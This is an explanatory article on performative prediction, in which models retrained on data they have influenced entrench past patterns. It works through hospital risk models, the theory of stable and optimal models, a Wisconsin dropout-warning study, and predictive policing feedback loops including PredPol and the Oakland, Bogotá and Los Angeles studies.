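# Predictive models that entrench the past: performative prediction and self-fulfilling forecasts

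## How a prediction can make itself come true

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it predicts, usually because someone bases a decision on it. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people often affects what it forecasts. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient will probably die, or a teacher who reads that a pupil will probably drop out, may then act differently. Developers fit statistical models to records of past cases, and the cases a model has influenced become part of the records they use to fit the next version. A pattern from the past can therefore outlast the conditions that produced it.

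Brian Christian brought this worry to a general readership in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about the difficulty of getting machine-learning systems to do what people want. One of his examples is that courts and police want to know who commits crimes, but their records show who was arrested. In a passage from page 76, reprinted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Christian points out that a system built on these records sees people who evade arrest as low-risk, while "the overpoliced, and wrongfully convicted" help to define what high risk looks like. Predictive policing worries him more because arrest data direct the policing that generates the next arrest data, "setting up a potential long-term feedback loop". The passage describes this mechanism but does not measure it in any city.

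Christian described the fear more broadly in a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published as *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*. He was discussing the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the street. As Christian understood it, the car's training data contained no jaywalkers. He was haunted by the idea that a model with an "impoverished view of the world" then "forces the world to conform to that". Later in the conversation he described how this could happen if cars trained without examples of jaywalking killed jaywalkers, people stopped jaywalking, and the model became correct. He called this "terraforming reality". The scenario is far-fetched for road traffic, but the logic is clear enough, and the book closes on the same idea. In a passage that Recto (2021) quotes at length in *The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian*,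 the worry is less that our models are false than that they "might become true".

Christian also rejects developers' assumption that a model will not change the reality it describes. "In almost all cases, this is false," he says, according to a passage in Untangled's *“AI Alignment” isn't a problem — it's a myth*. That is a strong claim, and how much a model changes reality varies a great deal from case to case.

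### The loop, step by step

Hospitals use models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, uses such a model as a running example. Suppose that 100 patients a year arrive with a certain condition, and that 40% would survive with full treatment and none without it. In the past, doctors gave full treatment to half of these patients, chosen more or less by chance, so each year's records show 20 survivors and 80 deaths.

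A model fitted to those records predicts an 80% chance of death for anyone with the condition. When the predicted risk is above 75%, the hospital's doctors stop trying to save the patient and provide comfort care. The next year, nobody with the condition gets full treatment, and all 100 patients die. The hospital adds these deaths to its records and retrains the model, which means fitting it again on data gathered while its previous version was in use. The predicted risk rises from 80% to 100%. The new records don't show that some of these patients could have lived, and collecting more data won't reveal it, because the hospital no longer gives full treatment to anyone with the condition.

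This is a feedback loop in which predictions shape decisions, decisions shape data, and the data shape the next model. It works through two effects that are easy to confuse. One is an effect on outcomes, as in the hospital, where acting on the prediction changes what happens to people. The other is an effect on records, where acting on the prediction changes which events somebody observes and writes down. If a tax office audits only the returns its model flags, it will find evasion only among those returns, even if the audits have not changed how honest any taxpayer is. Fybish and Susnjak, following an earlier classification by Pagan and colleagues, list loops of both kinds separately and note that they can occur together. For instance, a bank can push a borrower into default by charging a high interest rate, and also never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

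This difference affects how to repair the loop. The tax office can audit some returns at random to get an unbiased estimate of evasion. Better record-keeping would not help the hospital, because its records correctly show that the patients died.

### Predictions that fulfil and predictions that defeat themselves

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, while a self-defeating one makes it less likely. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), illustrates both with ordinary digital services. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers choose that road and make it busy.

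Self-defeating predictions are often intentional. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge. A high score triggers a follow-up, which keeps the patient well and makes the prediction wrong. The new records then show few returns among patients of this type. A model retrained on those records without data on the follow-up rates these patients as low-risk, so the hospital drops the follow-up and they start coming back.

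Something very close to this nearly happened in Pittsburgh, though doctors' decisions, not an earlier model, had shaped the data. Christian describes how Rich Caruana, a computer scientist, worked on predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The hospital records showed that patients with asthma died less often than others. The correlation was real, but it arose because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and put these patients almost directly into intensive care. A model would take away "the very care that the asthmatics are receiving," as Caruana says on page 84 of the book, in a passage reprinted by SuperSummary. The hospitals did not adopt his most accurate model, partly because Caruana himself argued against it, according to a review from Hofstra University (2025).

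If they had used it, the prediction of low risk would have made itself false, because patients marked as safe would have died in numbers that somebody might have noticed. Self-fulfilling predictions produce no such errors, because the outcomes match them.

### What sociologists and economists already knew

The sociologist Robert Merton named the phenomenon in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, the depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton required the prophecy to be false at the start. The term is looser in machine learning, where it covers any prediction that raises the probability of the predicted outcome, even if that outcome was already likely.

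Another example in his essay is closer to Christian's concern. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. The excluded workers could find few jobs except those that strikes opened up, and when they took them, the unionists took this as confirmation. Merton called this a "reign of error", in which the prophet points to what happened as proof of having been right all along.

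Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace economists' work on this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954 with a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon did so the same year with one about elections. Voters may flock to whoever the polls show ahead, or rally to the underdog, and Simon asked whether a pollster who knows this can still publish a correct forecast.

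Even when publishing a forecast changes the outcome, some forecast will be correct as long as a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Let ŷ be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome after people have heard it. The forecast is correct when R(ŷ) = ŷ. The gap R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at ŷ = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. Since R is continuous, the gap must be zero for some forecast. Suppose a candidate would get 40% of the vote after a forecast of 0%, and gains 3 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. Then R(ŷ) = 0.4 + 0.3ŷ, and a forecast of about 57% comes true.

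If people's response doesn't vary continuously with the forecast, an accurate forecast may not exist. For example, if every driver avoids a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and every driver takes it otherwise, no forecast will be right, because the road will be empty after a high forecast and jammed after a low one.

Even where it holds, the result guarantees only that some correct forecast exists. There may be more than one, and the outcome may be one that nobody wants. In Merton's bank example, let ŷ be the predicted share of depositors who will withdraw their money. If the forecaster announces ŷ = 0, nobody withdraws, and if the forecaster announces ŷ = 1, everybody does. Both forecasts are accurate, so the forecaster's choice between them determines whether the bank fails. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed this idea into a theory of machine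 learning for models that issue many individual predictions and learn from the results.

### Why accuracy after deployment proves little

The usual way to check a model in service is to compare its predictions with what then happened. At the hospital above, this check makes a harmful model look more accurate. In the old records, predicting death for every patient with the condition was right 80% of the time. Once doctors act on that prediction by withholding treatment, all of these patients die, and the model's measured accuracy rises to 100%.

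Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues worked this out formally in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2025. They call a model harmful if its use leaves some group of patients worse off than the previous practice did, and self-fulfilling if it separates good outcomes from bad ones at least as well after deployment as before. Their main result characterises a set of models that are both. In the core setting, the outcome is either good or bad, and doctors give or withhold a treatment depending on whether the predicted outcome clears a threshold.

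Their example is radiotherapy for cancer, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones all get radiotherapy. Six months later, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive, so a model fitted to these results predicts survival of 60% and 40%. The hospital then decides to spare patients the burden of radiotherapy if their predicted chance of survival is below 50%. But fast-growing tumours, although deadlier, also respond better to radiation. Without it, only 10 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours are alive at six months, 30 fewer than before the rule.

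The model now looks better by a standard measure, the AUC, which rises from 0.60 to 0.77 in this example. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Someone who monitored the model by its AUC would see the change as a success.

A calibration check would have caught the problem, at least the first time. A model is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. This model predicted 40% survival for the fast group, and 10% survived. But hospitals can't simply insist on calibration, because Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is no use for the decision. Assume that the same kinds of patients keep arriving and nothing else about their care changes. If the model is calibrated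 before deployment, its prediction for each group equals that group's survival rate under the old practice. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals the survival rate under the new practice. The two rates are therefore equal, so either the model changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to survival.

"No use" is a little harsh, since a hospital that learns to stop an ineffective treatment spares its patients the side effects. Still, a model that prevents deaths must lose its calibration, just as a harmful model does, so a rule that requires calibration would reject both.

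Retraining then removes even this warning. When refitted to the new data, the radiotherapy model predicts 10% survival for fast-growing tumours. The hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy, and 10% of these patients survive. Calibration is now perfect before and after the update, consistent with the theorem, because the update did not change treatment. The earlier version caused the harm, which is now part of the baseline. Detecting it requires comparing patients whose doctors use the model with similar patients whose doctors do not, ideally with patients assigned to the groups at random.

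This proof shows what can happen, but it doesn't establish how many hospital models behave this way. In at least one large system in another field, acting on predictions seems to have changed little. Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system that estimates each student's risk of dropping out and sorts students into risk categories. Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and colleagues examined nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). Perdomo and Hardt had helped found the theory of performative prediction, so they were unlikely to overlook an effect.

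The researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-offs between risk categories, because students with a high-risk label differ from those without one in many other ways. Students on either side of a cut-off are nearly alike, but the school sees different labels for them. If the labels matter, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The estimated jump was a single-digit percentage increase in graduation, and the data could not reliably rule out an effect of zero. The system did rank students accurately by their risk of dropping out.

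The dropout model's accuracy probably owes little to its own influence. Perdomo and colleagues found that information about a student's surroundings, such as the school and the district, would direct help about as efficiently as individual scores. This finding fits a simple explanation, that the predictions came true because nobody had substantially changed the conditions that lead students to drop out. A school board could not have told from the accuracy figures alone whether the predictions came true for this reason or because they had influenced the outcomes.

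The Wisconsin result counts against Christian's "almost all cases" if he meant changes large enough to matter. But the result may have more to do with the decision than with the prediction, because a label in a school's files influences what happens much less than a rule that stops a treatment. The study also measures the effect only for students near a cut-off, which leaves out students with very high scores, whom teachers might have given up on or rescued.

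## What happens when a model is retrained on the data it has changed

In the hospital example, retraining raised the predicted risk from 80% to 100%, and further retraining changed nothing. The theory that Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt published in 2020 explains when retraining stops changing a model, and how good the model is at that point.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed population, but in performative prediction the population depends on the model. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers a developer adjusts when fitting it. The distribution map D(θ) gives the population data that result from deploying the model with parameters θ. Risk(θ, D) is the average error, or loss, of model θ on data D.

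| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Performative risk | PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) | The model's average error on the data that its own deployment produces |
| Retraining | θₜ₊₁ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)) | The next model is the best fit to the data that the current model produced |
| Performatively stable model | θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) | Retraining on the data it produces would leave the model unchanged |
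| Performatively optimal model | θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) | No available model has a lower performative risk |

"Performative Prediction" (2020) calls retraining "repeated risk minimisation". The theory assumes that the distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice gives the same data distribution, whatever happened in between.

### Two groups and a biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. There are two groups of people, one with x = 1 and the other with x = −1. The model predicts that an event will happen with probability 1/2 + θx, and the actual probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. Here μ is half the gap between the groups' probabilities when there is no model, and ε is how strongly predictions pull outcomes towards themselves. In the table, both are 0.2, and error is the squared difference between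 prediction and outcome.

| Model | θ | Predictions for the two groups | Actual rates | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 0.250 |
| First retraining | 0.2 | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Second retraining | 0.24 | 74% and 26% | 74.8% and 25.2% | 0.189 |
| Third retraining | 0.248 | 74.8% and 25.2% | about 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
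| Stable model, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.333 | 83.3% and 16.7% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.183 |

Each new model predicts the rates that the previous one produced, and each time the rates move a little further apart. Once the model stabilizes, its predictions are exactly right. By then the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50, but nothing in the new data shows that the model caused the increase.

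The optimal model widens the gap to about 53 points and overstates it, predicting 67. Its error is still lower than the stable model's, because an event that happens 77% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 75% of the time. This reduces the error slightly more than overstating the gap increases it.

### When retraining converges

The paper's main theorem shows that retraining always converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity of the distribution map is ε. The distance between the data that two models produce is at most ε times the distance between their parameters. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance that the points must travel to turn one set into the other.

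The other two quantities describe the loss. Strong convexity, measured by γ, means that the loss curves upwards like a bowl around its lowest point. Smoothness, measured by β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. If the deployed model's parameters move by 1, the data move by at most ε, the slope changes by at most εβ, and the best-fitting model moves by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, every retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. In the coin example, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by 0.2, so it shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

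If outcomes jump in response to a small change in the prediction, a stable model may not exist. When drivers all avoid a road once a jam is forecast, retraining alternates for ever between predicting a jam and predicting a clear road. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that institutions often create such jumps, for example when school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off. The hospital's 75% rule is another example.

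Gradual feedback can also be too strong for retraining to settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the average outcome is ε times the prediction. With ε = 2, a prediction of 1 produces an average outcome of 2. Retraining then raises the prediction to 2, the average outcome becomes 4, and both keep growing without limit as retraining continues.

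Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge no matter how weak the feedback is. If the loss is linear in θ, the best model lies at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny change in the data can send it to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which the model switches ends at every retraining. They also prove that retraining can fail to converge without smoothness.

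These are worst cases, and retraining may still converge when the condition fails. The 2020 paper tests this in a simulation of credit scoring, using real records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. A simulated bank predicts default from ten features, and applicants adjust three of them to look safer: their use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. The value of ε sets how much these features change. Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Only the smallest value tested, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition.

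The researchers chose the rule for how applicants respond, and under that rule applicants' adjustments don't affect who defaults. The simulation therefore models people gaming a score and doesn't test whether a bank's predictions can cause defaults.

When the theorem's condition holds, there is only one stable model, and retraining reaches it from any starting point, so the initial model has no lasting effect. In the coin example, the loop exaggerates the underlying difference while it exists, but the gap shrinks quickly once that difference is gone. If the difference disappeared (μ = 0) while the stable model was in use, the gap would drop from 50 points to 10, and then to 2 after the next retraining.

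The more strongly a model's predictions influence outcomes, the longer past patterns persist through retraining. Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the average outcome always equals whatever the model predicts. Every model is then stable, so retraining would never replace an outdated first model.

### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but a different model might predict the data it produces more accurately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. A developer can check for stability by refitting the model to current data and seeing whether it changes, but generally can't tell from those data how any other model would perform after deployment.

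Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. If L is small, a stable model is nearly optimal. But Miller and colleagues point out that L is often so large that this bound rules out no models, and they show that retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

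In their example, with convenient numbers, the model is a single number θ, everyone's outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. The feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. Starting from θ = 1, retraining gives 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest, and so worst, at 0. (The negative values don't matter, since only differences between models count.) The first retraining lowers the loss on the existing data from −0.25 to −0.28, but people then respond to the new model and the loss rises to −0.14. Every later retraining also looks like an improvement but leaves the developer worse off. Nobody would use this loss in practice. The example proves that convergence guarantees nothing about a model's quality, but it doesn't show how often retraining does this badly.

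Calibration is not enough either. Perdomo proves that a developer can always find predictions that are calibrated after deployment, even if outcomes change abruptly in response. The proof assumes that the predictions affect outcomes but not people's features, and the developer may have to randomise the predictions. This result goes further than those of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, which did not show how to find a correct forecast efficiently.

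Such predictions can nevertheless be useless. Suppose a student's chance of graduating is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the model predicts (for predictions very near 50%, the chance falls just on the other side of 50%). A model that switches at random between predicting 50% and slightly more than 50% is calibrated for practical purposes. Its squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this setting, whereas predicting 0% or 100% for everyone would give an error of 0.01.

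### Minimising performative risk directly

Instead of retraining blindly, one could look for the model with the lowest performative risk. This requires knowing D(θ), even for models that nobody has deployed. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, finding an optimal model usually means exploring the whole distribution map. Proving that a model is optimal means comparing it with every alternative on the data that the alternative would produce.

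Miller and colleagues study two ways to minimize performative risk, the error a model makes on the data that its own deployment produces. In the first, a developer deploys slightly altered versions of a model, measures the error of each, and moves in the direction that lowers it. This requires few assumptions about how people respond, but if the performative risk has more than one local minimum, the developer can end up at one that isn't the lowest. The amount of data required also grows with the square of the number of parameters. In their own method, the developer deploys a series of randomly chosen models, estimates how the data shift with the parameters, and uses that estimate to predict the error of other models without deploying them. If the shift is linear, the amount of data required grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

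In the credit simulation, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the method of small alterations had not fully converged after a million. Both were more accurate than two forms of retraining when ε was 0.0001. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that stable models perform worse, but applicants hardly respond to the model at that value, so some of the difference may reflect how quickly the methods learn. The simulated applicants also respond linearly, as the two-stage method assumes. A real bank would have to discover the form of the response, and it could hardly do that by lending money according to randomly chosen models.

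A more serious objection is that a developer can lower performative risk by making people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts: learning, which means fitting current data better, and steering, which means changing the data so that it is easier to predict. In the coin example, switching from the stable to the optimal model worsens the fit to current data by 0.007, but steering reduces the error by 0.011. Fybish and Susnjak note that firms with high performative power, meaning a strong ability to change people's behaviour through predictions, can steer people towards whatever is more profitable.

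In the hospital example, the retrained model predicts certain death and has zero error because every patient dies. If the model instead predicted a 60% risk and doctors treated everyone, 60% would die. That prediction would be calibrated, but its squared error would be 0.24. A developer who minimised performative risk would therefore choose the first model, even though it leads to more deaths.

The usual reply is that the objective should include welfare as well as accuracy. Miller and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the loss for undesirable outcomes, such as a high average default rate. Suppose the hospital adds a penalty of w for each death. The average loss is then w without treatment and 0.24 + 0.6w with it, so the second model has the lower loss only if w is above 0.6. Somebody has to decide how much a death counts against prediction error, and too small a penalty would leave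 the harmful model in place.

The penalty would have no effect on retraining, because the deaths in the existing records are the same whichever model the hospital fits to them. To use the penalty, the hospital must know that 40% of patients would survive with treatment, which its records since deployment no longer show. The reply is right about what the objective should contain, but following it makes knowing D(θ) even more important.

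### Changing people and learning about them

Getting that knowledge is harder when a model has large effects. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who trains a model on a sample and then uses it on a whole population. For example, an employment agency might use a model to direct people at high risk of long-term unemployment to job training, first in Bavaria and then throughout Germany. The researchers prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do in the population than in the sample, and these limits rise with the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions.

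They illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. If a model is refitted to the changed data, its error in the original population is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be at most 0.30 higher than its error in the changed sample. Ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this and the changes for 0.29. The guarantee is weak, because the error is measured as log loss, and predicting 50% for everyone gives a log loss of 0.69. It also assumes that only people in the sample respond to the predictions. If everyone else responds too, the worst case is that people in the sample do what the model predicts while the rest of the population does the opposite. The researchers had no records of predictions, so they treated the changes as if the job centre's decisions had caused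 them.

In a further simulation, Rodemann and colleagues let the whole population respond and varied the share of people whom the agency sends to training from 1% to 50%. The guarantee weakened as the share grew, so an agency that helps more people has less reliable evidence about how its model will perform elsewhere. For the strongest guarantee, they recommend keeping the initial model and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond. The later data represent the original population poorly, but a developer needs the information they contain about the response to minimise performative risk.

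Language models may create a similar loop when companies train them on text from people whom earlier versions have influenced. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that such a loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. In their mathematical model, users treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. With 100 users, confidence in a false belief becomes inevitable once users and the AI each give the other's opinion more than a tenth of its stated weight. The researchers looked for signs of this in 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes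 they could test, though one of these results depended on how they measured variety. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that users share a false belief, and only an experiment that randomly varied what users saw could show whether the loop caused the narrowing.

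## Predictive policing: crime records that follow the patrols

The feedback loop that Christian feared in predictive policing works through an effect on records, because where officers patrol influences which crimes they record.

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen, not who will commit it. The best-known system is PredPol, which a company of the same name sold to US police departments. Its inputs are the type, place and time of past recorded crimes. The software divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side and estimates a crime rate for each. In the version that Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tried out with police, the rate in a box at time t is

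λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-run rate, and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the forecast by θω, and this boost then fades at rate ω. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks.

For each shift, officers get a map of the boxes with the highest rates and patrol them when they aren't answering calls. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a study of one large US jurisdiction that used PredPol, reports that the software recommended about six minutes an hour in each box.

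The comparison with earthquakes fails in one respect, because police are not everywhere. Seismographs are, as a critic quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens. A crime usually enters police records because a resident reported it or an officer discovered it. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of reports and police on the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). For drug possession, which has no victim to call the police, discovery by officers matters far more.

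### A model with one officer and two areas

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. Its colour decides which area the officer visits.
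2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The area that the officer didn't visit never gains a ball.

Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, but past records put 70 red balls and 30 black ones in the urn. Over 1,000 days at that split, the officer discovers about 70 crimes in 700 days in A and about 30 in 300 days in B. The new records also split 70 to 30, so they seem to confirm the old allocation, as they would for any other starting split. On average, retraining leaves the split unchanged, an example of performative stability.

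Chance moves the split, especially early on, but nothing in the process moves it towards the correct 50%. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 70 red and 30 black, A's share will probably end up between 61% and 79%. With 7 red and 3 black, early chance matters more, and there is a 9% chance that B ends up with most of the patrols.

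If the crime rates differ, the long-run result is more extreme. If A's rate is 10% and B's is 11%, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of them. When the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, B gets about 52.4% of the first new ones, which brings it more patrols and so an even larger share of the next balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100%.

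B can take a very long time to overtake A. If the records start at 70 to 30 in A's favour, the average rates imply that B would overtake A only after about 670,000 discovered crimes. Until then, the officer would spend more time in A, the safer area. When areas have similar crime rates, an old mistake that persists is therefore a greater practical danger than a runaway loop.

Patrols converge on one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates for two parts of Oakland, California, of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They removed each ball with a probability of 1% per round, because PredPol uses only recent records. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the busier area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

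Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they come from both areas wherever the officer is. If the crime rates are equal and residents report accurately, a 70–30 split moves back to 50–50. If the rates differ, part of the error remains. Suppose they are 10% in A and 20% in B, so B should get 67% of patrols. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, B's share settles at 73%. That is much better than the 100% it would reach from discoveries alone, but still too high, because B's extra patrols still produce extra discoveries.

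This error depends heavily on the share of records that come from officers. If discoveries made up only 6% of the records in the same example, B's share would be less than one percentage point too high. A forecast of burglaries, which victims usually report, is therefore much less exposed to this loop than a forecast of drug crime.

### Counting discovered crimes for less

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that filters the records before they reach the software. The police keep each discovered crime with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols, and discard the rest. In the example with equal crime rates, this gives:

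| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days on patrol | 700 | 300 |
| Crimes discovered | 70 | 30 |
| Chance of keeping each record | 30% | 70% |
| Records kept | 21 | 21 |

The filtered records show equal crime, and as they accumulate, the patrols move towards an equal split. To waste less data, we can keep every record and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 70/0.7 = 100 for A and 30/0.3 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people were more likely than others to be in the sample. Reported crimes don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

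Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol's published algorithm, in simulations with the Oakland data. The forecasts varied wildly from run to run without the filter. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split.

The correction accounts for where officers go but not for what they do there. Suppose officers search twice as many people per day in A and so discover 140 crimes instead of 70. The filter keeps 42 of these and 21 from B, so A appears to have twice as much crime as B. The filter also doesn't help if victims in one area are less willing to call the police. Ensign and colleagues assume that both discoveries and reports track the true crime rate, and they acknowledge that their solutions might fail without this assumption. They also treat crime rates as fixed, which ignores the main purpose of a patrol, preventing crime.

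### Oakland and the question of which crimes go in

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had demonstrated the loop on real records a year earlier, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

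Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on these records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents' neighbourhoods, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This simulation had no feedback. To add it, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and included those extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates for targeted and untargeted places then grew.

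The comparison with the health survey is good evidence that the records were unrepresentative, though it applies national rates of drug use to one city. The feedback result is weaker evidence because the 20% is an assumption. The Markup (2021) notes that the study also did not use any predictions PredPol had issued to a police department.

According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it didn't forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to treating the Oakland study as a description of the product, but in making it PredPol also concedes the main point, that police data can reflect officers' choices about enforcement. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because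 health surveys offer an independent check on it. She added that residents' reports could be biased too.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested that possibility for Bogotá. The city was a realistic choice because Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos had already built a PredPol-like model for it in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018). In a survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% between districts. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match the survey, removed the crimes that victims would not have reported, and fitted a PredPol-like model to the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 kilometre-wide squares with the highest predicted crime.

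In Usaquén, the district with the highest share of victims and the lowest reporting rate, the model picked only about 20% as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it picked 126% as many as there really were. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to qualify for patrols. Part of the harm is that high-crime areas lose protection, which is easy to overlook in a debate about over-policing.

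Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate to correct for unreported crime brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth. But the model often picked the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate doesn't show which squares are missing records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a newer method that flags areas whose records differ from those of similar areas. It can show an auditor where to look, but it doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

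Patrols have no effect on crime or reporting in the Bogotá simulation, so it has no feedback loop. It shows that a forecast can be wrong from the start even if the police train it without the crimes their officers discover. Retraining would not correct the error, because the next year's reports would have the same gaps.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. Either PredPol's algorithm or the department's analysts chose the boxes, depending on a random daily assignment that the officers didn't know. The algorithm used recorded burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

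In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on the analysts' days with arrests on the algorithm's days and found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested (p = 0.70). In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, Black people made up 66% of arrests on the analysts' days and 67% on the algorithm's. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company, as they disclose in the published version.

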